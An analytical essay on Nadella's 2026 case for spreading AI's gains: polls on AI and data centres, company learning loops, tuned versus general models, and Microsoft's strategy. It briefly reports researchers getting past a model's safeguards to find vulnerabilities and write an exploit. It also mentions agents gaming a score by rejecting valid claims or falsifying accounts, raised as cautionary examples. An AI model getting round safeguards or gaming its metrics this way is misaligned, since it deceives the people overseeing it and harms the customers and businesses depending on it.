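In July 2026 almost 200 people signed "We Must Act Now", a statement hosted by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. They included 15 Nobel laureates, according to *Almost 200 economists warn of AI-driven job displacement* (Nusca, 2026). Brynjolfsson also signed, as did non-economists including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI chief financial officer Sarah Friar.

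The wording is more cautious than the headline. The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in much less time. They mention "large-scale job displacement" as a risk and "major gains in living standards" as an opportunity, and they call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI towards complementing people.

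This is a warning about what might happen, so it isn't evidence that AI has already hollowed out an industry. It shows that concern about displacement extends well beyond executives with a commercial interest, though a few of them signed it.

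## Will the public refuse an AI economy run by a few firms?

Many Americans are already resisting AI, but only partly for the reason Nadella gave. Most distrust the leaders of AI companies, think the technology is developing too fast and oppose data centres near their homes. Their main worries are jobs, safety and electricity, which would trouble them just as much if many companies sold AI models. Pollsters also find resentment of big technology companies' power, but there is little sign yet that it decides how people vote.

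### What would count as a refusal

Nadella wrote that the political economy would not tolerate a world in which a few models take all the value. That world does not exist yet. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was roughly breaking even and OpenAI was losing billions.

Suppose that by 2030 three model companies earn more than the rest of the software industry combined. Nadella would be right if governments then broke them up, taxed them specially or took a stake in them, or if customers left in large numbers. If the three kept their profits for years while the public complained but kept paying, he would be wrong. But he set no deadline, so he could always reply that the public would refuse later, since the backlash against Chinese imports was also slow to develop.

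A county that blocks a data centre because it fears for its water supply hinders AI companies, but it is not objecting to how few of them there are. Blocking the data centre may even help the largest companies, because a shortage of computing power hurts a newcomer more than a company that already has plenty.

### Social permission from January to June

Nadella had already raised the risk of losing public permission on 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He told Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, that the industry could "quickly lose even the social permission to take something like energy". He said this would happen if the tokens it made with the energy did not improve health, education, public services and the competitiveness of businesses. PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026) also reports his example of a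 doctor who has more time for patients because AI writes up the notes and enters the billing codes.

In that version, permission depends on whether AI is useful. Nadella separately raised the question of who benefits, as a point about investment. He said AI would prove to be a bubble unless its benefits were "much more evenly spread", according to The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026). He reasoned that AI companies cannot keep growing if their customers gain nothing. Angelo (2026), in *Satya Nadella's biggest AI bubble warning yet*, cites a PwC survey of chief executives in which 56 per cent said their companies had got nothing out of AI.

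By early June, Microsoft had promised to pay its way for electricity, avoid using local water and add to the tax base around its data centres. Ben Thompson of Stratechery asked Nadella why the company didn't pay residents a dividend instead. Nadella said he was open to the idea, because the industry had to "do what it takes to get that permission". He also criticised the industry's "self-obsession about our own glory", and asked why anybody would want the industry to succeed if it didn't create opportunity.

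Nadella's essay of 14 June changed the condition again, to whether AI hollows out other industries. A company could meet the condition he set at Davos in January and still fail this one. In the insurance example, the single seller of the underwriting model would meet the Davos condition because its tokens were useful and made nine insurers more efficient. It would fail the June condition because it kept the whole gain.

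### Fear of the technology

Opinion polls show that general public support for the AI industry is weak. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Majorities of Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought it was developing too quickly.

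About eight in ten of the same people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half rated promoting innovation that highly.

Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86 per cent would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down.

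These polls don't show that people object to having so few AI companies. Someone who fears losing control of AI might prefer three closely watched developers to three hundred. The polls are also American, and Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) finds Americans more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs than people in most of the 32 countries it surveyed. Nadella didn't limit his claim about the political economy to one country, so it might hold in the United States and fail in countries where people like AI more.

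### Resentment of big companies

Several polls come closer to Nadella's point. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) describes a survey of 1,002 registered voters on 12–15 June, around the time the essay appeared. In the survey, 52 per cent said big technology companies were a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47 per cent said big government was the greater threat. In 2019 the figures were 35 and 58 per cent.

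In a July YouGov poll of 1,275 adults, 71 per cent said technology companies have too much power and 2 per cent said they have too little. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) notes that the findings suit the group that paid for the poll, the Little Tech Association, which represents smaller technology companies. In the same poll, 68 per cent supported using existing antitrust laws against technology companies and 3 per cent opposed it. The other 29 per cent took neither side, so many people may not have thought about it much.

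Some evidence points the other way. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited Gallup data in which nearly six in ten Americans worried most about big government and just over one in three about big business, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Both results can be right, because a voter may resent Google and Meta while thinking well of business in general.

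These questions also don't distinguish Microsoft from other firms. People were calling companies like Microsoft "Big Tech" long before most of them had heard of Anthropic. If voters turned against a handful of powerful firms, they would probably turn against Microsoft too, despite Nadella's warning.

People seem to agree with complaints about concentrated power in AI more than they volunteer them. When Fox News asked voters to describe their feelings about AI, the replies included "dangerous", threats to jobs (5 per cent) and stopping data centres (1 per cent). The published list has no category for a few companies holding too much power. But in a survey of 2,064 adults on 13–15 May, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found that large majorities thought AI companies promote AI to gain more power and to replace workers.

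In a June survey by the research firm Verasight, 69 per cent of respondents supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 2026). Support was still 64 per cent when the question mentioned that Senator Bernie Sanders backed the idea (InvestmentNews, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*, 2026). Half of Anthropic, at its May valuation of $965 billion, would be worth about $1,400 per American.

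Support like this often shrinks once opponents explain the costs. For example, investors might put much less money into AI if they expected to lose half of what they owned. Even so, the result complicates Nadella's argument. A public fund would leave the same few companies in charge and share out their profits, so its supporters may only want to be paid and may not need every firm to build a learning loop.

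Just Capital (2026), a non-profit that polls the public about corporate behaviour, found a similar gap between the public and business. In one survey, 65 per cent of Americans thought everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Corporate leaders preferred to put the gains into research (72 per cent) and returns to shareholders (54 per cent). Separately, Just Capital found that the share of Americans who expect AI to help economic growth rose from 47 per cent in autumn 2025 to 59 per cent in summer 2026.

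### Data centres

Public opinion has most clearly turned into action in the opposition to data centres. The Gallup figures below come from *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), and the details of Gallup's sample come from The Washington Times (2026). TechRadar (2026) reported the August poll, which Embold Research carried out for Heatmap Pro.

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Oppose a local data centre | Strongly oppose |
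|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2–18 March | 1,000 adults | About 70% | 48% |
| Fox News, 12–15 June | 1,002 registered voters | 67% | 43% |
| Heatmap Pro, mid-August | 2,045 registered voters | 75% | – |

The three polls surveyed different groups of people, so the small differences between them are weak evidence of a trend. Pollsters who repeated their questions found that opposition was growing. In the Heatmap poll, the share of voters who would strongly support a local data centre fell from 13 to 4 per cent in a year. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centres rose 12 points from 49 per cent in the four months between two identical surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Policy Center.

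Some opponents object to AI data centres anywhere in the country, not just near their homes. In August, a poll of 760 people for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), *The New York Times* and Siena University found that six in ten likely voters in Pennsylvania did not want the United States to build AI data centres at all. The Inquirer called the issue a flash point in the race for governor.

The reasons people give are mostly practical. Those in the Gallup poll included quality of life (22 per cent), the cost of living (20 per cent) and pollution (16 per cent), while 14 per cent had a negative view of AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered a poll in February in which 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21 per cent named job losses. But some protesters object to the companies themselves. At a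 rally in Philadelphia on 13 August, Sharmin Hossain carried a sign reading "DUMP BIG TECH" and told WHYY that the companies behind data centres were unaccountable and were expanding surveillance.

This fits what Nadella said at Davos better than what he wrote in June. People are refusing to give up electricity for something they don't think helps them. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, a survey of more than 3,200 adults, argues that the industry planned for land, water and power but never treated public opinion as a resource that could run out. Microsoft has its own data centres to build, so it has as much to lose from public opposition as anyone.

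### Voters and lawmakers

A public refusal will reach the AI companies themselves only if voters care enough about AI to choose candidates based on it. So far AI is a minor issue for most of them. Only 16 per cent named it as a policy priority in September, according to *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), more than double the share in December but still far below the shares for the cost of living and jobs.

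The results are more dramatic when pollsters ask about AI directly. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on 29 September, found that 71 per cent of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter rules for AI. But voters who prefer such candidates can still base their vote on other issues, such as grocery prices.

Voters also lack an obvious party to turn to. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. Quinnipiac University found a larger Democratic lead, 42 to 29 per cent. The wording may explain the difference, because Quinnipiac's respondents had to volunteer the answer that the parties were no different, and only 13 per cent did. Quinnipiac also polled registered voters, whereas AP-NORC polled all adults.

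President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, arguing that this would give China an advantage, and has attacked communities that block data centres. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of his handling of AI. His position leaves much of the lawmaking to the states. Their best-known AI law so far, California's 2025 safety act, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but does not limit their size or their share of the profits.

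The industry is also spending to shape the rules. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. The backers probably expect some public opposition, since they would otherwise have little need for the fund. But the money could help them avoid the refusal that Nadella predicts, especially while few voters rank AI among their priorities.

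### Using AI while distrusting it

People keep using AI, whatever opinion of it they give pollsters. In Fox News's June survey, 18 per cent of voters used it every day, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) put daily use of chatbots at about one in four adults in February, and Boudreau reports that a majority now use AI at least once a day. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as using AI. Someone who reads an automatic summary above their search results might answer yes to one question and no to another.

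Anger about data centres rose much faster over the past year than worry about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was still 52 per cent in June 2026.

Using a product is weak evidence that someone accepts the company that makes it. An office worker may use Copilot because her employer requires it, and plenty of people who want tougher rules for social media still have accounts. In the Little Tech Association's poll, 72 per cent had used AI in the past three months, and more than three in five of those users had a good experience, but fewer than one in five of all respondents trusted big technology companies to manage how AI develops.

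Familiarity with AI may still soften opposition. Fox News reported that 54 per cent of voters who used AI at least weekly favoured having data centres built in their area, compared with 32 per cent of all voters. This could mean that using AI makes people more willing to accept its drawbacks, or only that people who already like AI use it more. If use does change minds, the industry may gain more public acceptance by giving people useful answers than from any change in who owns the models.

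### Executives who predict job losses

Nadella gives sensible advice on persuasion when he complains about AI leaders who forecast mass job losses while asking for more electricity. But his version of their forecasts, "all white-collar jobs are gone", goes further than the best-known ones. Dario Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs within one to five years. Sam Altman forecast significant losses and later said he was "delighted" to have been wrong. Microsoft's own Mustafa Suleyman predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar *tasks* within 12 to 18 months. His forecast was circulating by February 2026, so its deadline is about August 2027. Automating most of an accountant's tasks might eliminate her job, or it might leave her to check the results and talk to clients.

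Amodei responds to complaints like Nadella's by saying that the people building AI have a duty to be honest about what is coming. If his forecast is right, withholding it would save no jobs and would leave people less time to prepare. Students choosing a degree need the warning now, as do state governments estimating how much they may have to pay in unemployment benefits. Economists gave America's factory towns little such warning about Chinese imports.

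Firms might not win much permission by staying silent either. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent in April 2025. In a survey reported by Gizmodo, distrust exceeded trust by 41 percentage points for the claim that AI won't cause widespread job losses, and by 20 points for the claim that AI's productivity would benefit everyone.

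The case for honesty is weaker if the forecasts are bad. Executives have a commercial reason to make them, because an AI that can replace half of all junior staff sounds like a good investment. A wrong forecast can also do damage before anyone corrects it, if companies stop hiring trainees or students avoid professions that would have needed them. Altman's change of mind shows the risk is real, though he deserves some credit for admitting the mistake.

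A forecast is more useful if it includes a number, a date and reasons, so that others can check it. By that standard, Amodei and Suleyman did better than Nadella, who gave no figure or date for the displacement he expects.

An executive can also predict large job losses and ask for resources without contradicting himself if he offers the public something in return, such as the dividend Thompson suggested, or calls for slower AI development. Ortutay and Sanders report that by October, leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Those calls make their warnings easier to take seriously, though Anthropic, for one, has kept committing huge sums to computing power.

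## Can a company keep its know-how while renting AI models?

Nadella advises companies to rent AI models and own everything around them. Records, tests and documents are fairly easy to keep because they work with any model. Prompts and agents often need repairs when the model changes, and a company that has tuned a model's weights (its parameters) has to tune the replacement from scratch.

### The parts of a learning loop

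Nadella's June essay, most of which Climateer Investing reproduces, describes a learning loop that includes private tests, practice environments and a searchable company memory. Four days later, Microsoft's *Outcome-driven learning systems* (2026) explained how engineers could build such a loop. Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent to assess water damage claims.

The loop begins with records of work, which engineers call traces. The trace of one claim would show which documents the agent opened, which tools it used, what payment it proposed and what a claims handler then changed. As in the underwriting example, the handler's correction is the most useful part.

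The insurer also needs a private evaluation, a test of how well a model does the work that it keeps from outsiders. The test consists of past claims and a rubric for scoring the answers. On a water-damage claim, the agent might earn points for applying the right deductible, citing a real clause of the policy and sending suspicious claims to a person. Nadella told Stratechery that such tests may be the most important intellectual property a firm creates, and that companies should keep revising them as the AI fails in new ways.

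A reinforcement learning environment is a practice version of the workplace. Microsoft compares it to a flight simulator. In it, the agent could look up policies and approve payments without moving real money, and the rubric would score each attempt. Microsoft has joined OpenEnv, an open standard that has every environment accept the same basic commands, such as restarting or taking a step. That should let a company connect a new model without rebuilding the environment.

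The knowledge base holds searchable copies of the insurer's manuals and past decisions. When a claim involves a burst pipe, the system finds the relevant rule and sends the model only that passage, which uses fewer tokens than sending the whole manual.

Finally, the insurer can train some of its know-how into a model's weights. Documents are better for rules that change, because someone can update a document in minutes. They also make access easier to control. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026), which announced the company's tuning service, says that only people with access to the underlying data can use a model trained on it. Few employees may therefore be able to use a model trained on confidential files from several departments, whereas a search tool can check permissions for each document.

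### Climbing the hill

Hill-climbing resembles walking uphill in fog. The walker can't see the summit but can take a small step and go back if the ground falls away. In a learning loop, the height of the ground is the score *S* on the private evaluation:

keep a change if *S*(after) > *S*(before)

The score should come from cases the system has not practised on. Otherwise it could do well by memorising the answers to old claims.

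The cheapest changes don't alter the model's weights. Engineers, or another AI program, can rewrite the prompt, improve the descriptions of tools or write down a procedure for one type of claim. In Microsoft's example, changes like these raised a customer-support agent's score from 0.60 to 0.92. Microsoft's SkillOpt method edits a single written procedure and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on held-out examples. Microsoft reports that this improved one frontier model's accuracy by more than 20 points across six benchmarks.

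To change the weights by reinforcement learning, engineers have the model attempt many tasks and adjust the weights so that higher-scoring attempts become more likely. Standard methods train only on what the agent writes and ignore the replies it gets from the company's systems. A Microsoft method called ECHO also trains the model to predict those replies:

total loss = loss on the agent's actions + λ × error in predicting the replies

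Training reduces the total loss, in which λ sets how much the predictions count, so λ = 0 gives the standard method. In one recorded task, replies made up 4,659 of the 5,247 tokens the model could learn from. Microsoft reports that ECHO roughly doubled first-attempt success on held-out command-line tasks. Training is sensitive to λ, however, and one model collapsed at 0.05 but was stable at 0.005. A model trained this way would learn how the insurer's claims system behaves, but that knowledge would be in its weights, which are the hardest part of the loop to move.

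Hill-climbing also depends on a good score. If an insurer rewards an agent for low payments, the agent may reject valid claims. Nadella gave a similar warning on a September podcast, saying that an agent told to improve a company's working capital might falsify its accounts (林, 2026, *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*, in Chinese).

The score may not reflect some know-how. In unhypedai's *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable*, the adviser Stuart Winter-Tear leaves open whether records and corrections can fully capture tacit knowledge. An experienced handler who senses that a story is wrong may write only "refer to investigator" in the file.

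### Replacing the model

Nadella judges a company's control by whether it can replace a "generalist" model without losing the "company veteran" expertise in its learning system. Some of his versions of this test are stricter than others. On a podcast summarised in Podcast Digest's *The Rise of the Full-Stack Builder and Hyper-Leveraged Generalist*, he asked whether a company using model A can "switch it to model B and climb up". In July he wrote that evaluation results should keep improving after any given model is gone, according to State of AI's *Microsoft Is Reducing Its Dependence on Frontier Models* (2026). By September he said only that a company is locked in if its results collapse when it replaces the model.

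Suppose the insurer's old model handles 180 of 200 test claims correctly. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The insurer switches to a cheaper model and changes nothing else, and the score drops to 164 because some of the insurer's prompts relied on how the old model behaved. The new model, for instance, fills in a form incorrectly and sends too many simple claims to a person. Engineers rewrite the prompts and tool descriptions, and the score rises to 184.

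| | Old model | New model, no repairs | New model, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 200 | 180 (90%) | 164 (82%) | 184 (92%) |
| Model cost per claim | $0.50 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| One-off cost of repairs | – | – | $32,000 |

The repairs take 240 hours of engineers' time at $100 an hour, 70 hours of claims specialists' time at $80, and 40 runs of the test at $0.30 a claim:

24,000 + 5,600 + 2,400 = $32,000

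The new model saves $0.20 a claim. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year saves $20,000 annually and needs 19 months to recover the cost of switching, by which time it may want to switch again. An insurer with a million claims a year recovers the cost in two months. Swapping models is therefore much more practical for companies that repeat the same task a huge number of times.

The test is large enough to detect the first drop but not to show that the repaired system beats the old one. Suppose the repaired system gets 12 claims right that the old one got wrong, and 8 wrong that the old one got right, for a lead of 4 claims. If the two systems were equally good, chance would typically produce a gap of about √(12 + 8), or 4.5 claims, so the lead could easily be luck. With 2,000 claims and the same proportions, the lead would be 40 claims, while the typical gap from chance would be only about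 14.

This insurer passes Nadella's test, though it meets the stricter versions only after spending $32,000. Passing doesn't prove that a company has anything to protect. One that uses AI only to summarise emails can change models without losing expertise, because it never put any into its AI system.

### What moves and what stays behind

As Waters points out, "token capital" lumps together several kinds of asset. A company may own some of them and rent others, and some remain more useful than others if it switches models.

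| Part of the loop | What happens when the model changes |
|---|---|
| Records of work and documents | Move unchanged, if the company can export them |
| Test cases and rubrics | Move unchanged |
| Practice environment | Mostly moves, especially under an open standard |
| Search index | Moves, unless the company also changes the model behind its search tool |
| Prompts and tool descriptions | Move, but often need rewriting |
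| Agent behaviour | May change in ways that only new tests reveal |
| Tuned weights | Do not transfer to a different model |

The search index is an exception among the documents because many search tools rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that a model produces to represent the meaning of a passage. Embeddings from one model don't work with another. An insurer can avoid this problem by keeping the model that runs the search when it changes the one that assesses claims.

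In September Nadella called for standards that would make models easier to combine. He asked why companies can't reuse a "KV cache" with models from different families. This cache stores a model's intermediate calculations about text it has already read, so the model doesn't have to repeat them. Sharing it would be hard, because the stored numbers are specific to the model that produced them. By asking for such standards, Nadella also conceded that models are not yet as easy to swap as his advice requires.

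Tuned weights cause the most trouble because they are adjustments to one particular model. An insurer that adopts a different model must pay for training again, though it can reuse its records and environment. The licence determines whether it can keep the old tuned model. A company that tunes an open-weight model has its own copy. Microsoft announced licences for the weights of its MAI models in November, but customers may run them only in Azure (Dobler, 2026, *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*). Microsoft does not publish the weights (Maldonado, 2026, *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure*).

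In the Stratechery interview, Ben Thompson said the deep customisation Nadella described was possible only with MAI models. "That's correct," Nadella replied. Part of the reason, according to Latent Space's *Microsoft Build*, is that almost all the frontier laboratories have stopped letting customers fine-tune their models.

Nadella's answer was a little too strong. Later in the interview, he said customers could tune an open-weight model elsewhere and use it in Copilot. Microsoft's engineers also ran ECHO on a small model from Qwen, an open-weight family. So a company can train its know-how into Microsoft's models or open-weight ones, but generally not into the most capable models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

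### Small tuned models against large general ones

That restriction matters less if a small tuned model can do the job as well as a large general one. Microsoft's best-known demonstration is with Land O'Lakes, an American dairy cooperative that wanted to automate some of the work of formulating butter. *The Enormous Potential For Microsoft Frontier Fine Tuning* (Bersin, 2026) says the company tuned a copy of MAI-Thinking-1 on thousands of internal documents, messages and emails that employees had written while doing that work. A Microsoft product manager said the result was more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and ten times more cost-efficient. Bersin's company is a Microsoft partner, and he doesn't say how many cases the test covered.

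Nadella told Stratechery that in this demonstration a model with 5 billion parameters delivered the same outcome as one with 500 billion. That doesn't fit MAI-Thinking-1, which has a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token, according to gonioai's *Build day, MAI models, and an NVIDIA flood* (2026). Another MAI model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, uses 5 billion of its 137 billion parameters for each token, so Nadella may have meant that one or been speaking loosely. If he meant MAI-Code-1-Flash, "5 billion" understates its size, since the computers that run it still have to store all 137 billion parameters.

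The tenfold saving may also be an estimate. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), a keynote transcript, makes the same claim for a model tuned for Excel. According to a footnote, Microsoft projected the figure from published prices and the relative cost of running models of different sizes. The figure is for output tokens per dollar, so if the tuned model needed twice as many tokens to finish a job as the model it was compared with, the job would be only five times cheaper.

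Results from products in daily use are better evidence. In July, Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) reported that a version of MAI-Code-1-Flash, trained further in an Excel environment, was on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks, based on users' feedback. The Excel version could also run on older, cheaper chips. This comparison doesn't cover rare and difficult tasks, where a large model would probably have its biggest advantage.

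Companies can send those difficult tasks to a larger model. Suleyman (2026), in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, writes that Microsoft's small security model handles up to 90 per cent of tasks in a system that saves GPT-5.4 for the hardest 10 per cent. The system beat Anthropic's Mythos by 12 points on a security benchmark at half the cost. As Kobsik (2026), in *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier*, points out, the result depends on OpenAI's models as well as Microsoft's. If the small model costs a tenth as much per task, the average cost is:

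0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19

The company saves 81 per cent but still has to rent a large model.

By November Microsoft was advertising bigger gains. Microsoft AI's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own* states that a tuned model for AT&T beat GPT-6.1 Sol at standard 5G network analysis and was 50 times cheaper. Woven by Toyota tuned a model to correct breaches of a coding standard for car software. In 44 per cent of cases where fixes from frontier models had needed human rework, the tuned model's fix was ready to use. That is useful, but it covers only cases the frontier models got wrong, and the tuned model might have failed on others they got right.

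Microsoft's own human-resources department reports that the share of tasks completed successfully rose from 13 to 87 per cent with Frontier Tuning. Microsoft doesn't say in the announcement how much of this gain came from training the model's weights and how much from giving the agent the right documents, which any model could have used.

All these figures come from Microsoft or from customers it chose to feature. Microsoft's own scientists had earlier found contrary evidence. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), by Harsha Nori and colleagues, compared GPT-4, without special medical tuning, to Med-PaLM 2, a model Google had tuned for medicine. With carefully designed prompts, GPT-4 beat Med-PaLM 2 by a wide margin. Neither model was small, so the study provides little evidence about cost, but it shows that a strong general model with a good prompt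 can outperform a specialised one.

Tuned models also age. Microsoft compared its Excel model with GPT-5.4 in June and GPT-5.6 in July, and by November it was measuring customers' tuned models against GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that tuned a model in June to beat GPT-5.4 would have to test it again, and perhaps retrain it, to know whether it was still ahead. Tuning pays for itself only if:

claims per year × saving per claim × years in use > cost of tuning

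Suppose tuning costs $200,000 and cuts the insurer's cost from $0.50 to $0.05 a claim. With a million claims a year, the insurer recovers its money in a little over five months, but with 100,000 it needs more than four years. If a new general model can then process a claim for $0.20, tuning saves only $0.15 a claim, and recovering the $200,000 takes 16 months even with a million claims a year.

Nadella acknowledges that an earlier wave of fine-tuning "kind of didn't work", which he blames on a lack of tools and data. The tools and data have improved since, but so have general models.

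### Do the model and the harness belong together?

The harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and permissions and runs it as an agent. Nadella wants companies to keep it separate from the model. On Microsoft's July earnings call, he said this separation lets companies swap out any model, according to Silicon Canals.

Thompson doubted that the model and the harness can stay separate. He told Nadella that the integration that matters seems to be "increasingly between the models and the harness themselves". He had heard that changing models in GitHub Copilot was harder than it looked, and he thought Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work that Microsoft had developed with Anthropic, might work only as a complete package. If he is right, a company that insists on a swappable model will get a worse agent than one that buys both parts from the same lab.

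Nadella replied that the models behind Cowork were interchangeable too. He said Microsoft used the same harness for coding, security and office work, and his own copy of Cowork already ran mostly on GPT. Thompson conceded the point, but before publication he added a note that Microsoft's documentation still described Cowork as using Anthropic's models. Nadella may have been using a newer version than customers had.

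Some of Nadella's own remarks support Thompson. He attributed Anthropic's success in coding to a new model together with its "agent loop", the cycle in which an agent acts, checks the result and acts again. In September he said that product innovation combining a model with the framework around it is the real driver of adoption.

Microsoft's results also support him. The company trained MAI-Code-1-Flash inside the GitHub Copilot harness, and developers there accepted the model's code about 10 per cent more often than code from two rival small models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of that lead may come from the fit between model and harness. Microsoft AI attributes its progress to access to the whole product, including the model, the harness and the tests.

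Suleyman recommends optimising models and harnesses together, but he also writes that every model in a product should be replaceable. Engineers can do both if they train the model to suit the harness and don't build the harness around one model. The harness will then accept a replacement, though the new model will probably do worse at first because it wasn't trained in that harness. Companies can therefore swap models, as Nadella says, but they may lose quality, as Thompson says. The insurer can measure its own loss, which was 16 claims out of 200 before repairs.

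### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the American government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company said in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for every customer that day. Its other models stayed available.

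Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

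The version that came back had a new filter that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, and the system passed blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of worse performance within days. A company with a private evaluation could have measured the difference on its own work.

Few companies can have depended heavily on a three-day-old model, so the block probably did limited damage. A longer block, or one affecting an established model, would be more serious, because a company that loses its model overnight has no time to repair the replacement before using it. If the insurer handled 100,000 claims a year and had to run the unrepaired replacement for 19 days, it would make about 420 more mistakes than usual. At $50 each, they would cost $21,000, less than the $32,000 that preparing a second model in advance would have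 cost. With a million claims a year, the mistakes would cost about $210,000, and a spare would clearly be worthwhile.

Suleyman wrote in July that every business must assume any one model "could disappear". But a second supplier is not always the solution. In June the quickest replacement for Fable 5 was another Anthropic model. Switching to OpenAI would not have removed the political risk either, because Washington had also asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). An insurer running a somewhat less capable open-weight model on its own computers could have kept working through both restrictions.

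## Why would Microsoft gain from cheap, interchangeable models?

Microsoft earns most of its profit from office software and cloud computing, and its customers increasingly buy AI models to use with both. Cheaper models would leave those customers with more to spend and probably lead them to use Microsoft's products more. But Microsoft also owns about a quarter of OpenAI, takes a cut of its revenue and rents it computers, so lower model prices would also cost Microsoft money. Microsoft would gain most clearly if Anthropic's prices fell.

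### Cheap computers and MS-DOS

The advice to "commoditize your complements" comes from *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky on his blog, Joel on Software. A complement is a product people usually buy with another, such as petrol with a car. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people go there, and hotels can fill more rooms or charge more for them. A hotel owner would therefore like airlines to compete until fares barely cover their costs. Spolsky calls this lowest sustainable price the commodity price, and says it arises when many competitors sell indistinguishable goods.

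His main example is the personal computer. IBM built its PC from standard parts and published a manual showing how they connected, so that other companies would make cheap printers and memory cards for it. Those companies soon used the manual to copy the whole machine. They still needed an operating system, and IBM had licensed its own from Microsoft, which had deliberately kept the licence non-exclusive. Microsoft sold the same software, as MS-DOS, to Compaq and hundreds of other manufacturers. They undercut one another until PCs were very hard to sell at a profit, while each cheap PC they sold created demand for another copy of MS-DOS.

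Sofi thinks Nadella is repeating this move, with models in place of PCs and Microsoft's cloud in place of MS-DOS. The second comparison is weaker. MS-DOS became so profitable because rival PC makers all bought it, whereas a company that wants to run a model can rent computers from Amazon or Google instead. Microsoft's office software is a better match, since a typical large customer already keeps its emails, documents and access permissions there.

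Whether models can become a commodity is also uncertain. Spolsky could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and it worked at once, but he found software much harder to replace. StarOffice was free and still struggled against Microsoft Office, because people had to learn it and convert their files. He avoided a browser he otherwise liked because it lacked one keyboard shortcut. Models are harder to replace than a hard drive but easier than such software. Almost any of them will accept a question in plain English, but the insurer in the earlier example got 16 fewer correct answers out of 200 when it changed models without repairing its prompts.

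### What Microsoft sells

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to American regulators, shows where its profit comes from.

| Year to June 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Operating profit, $ billion | Kept from each $100 of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office software, business applications and LinkedIn | 140.0 | 83.9 | $60 |
| Cloud and server software | 137.8 | 57.0 | $41 |
| PCs, Xbox and search advertising | 54.1 | 14.4 | $27 |

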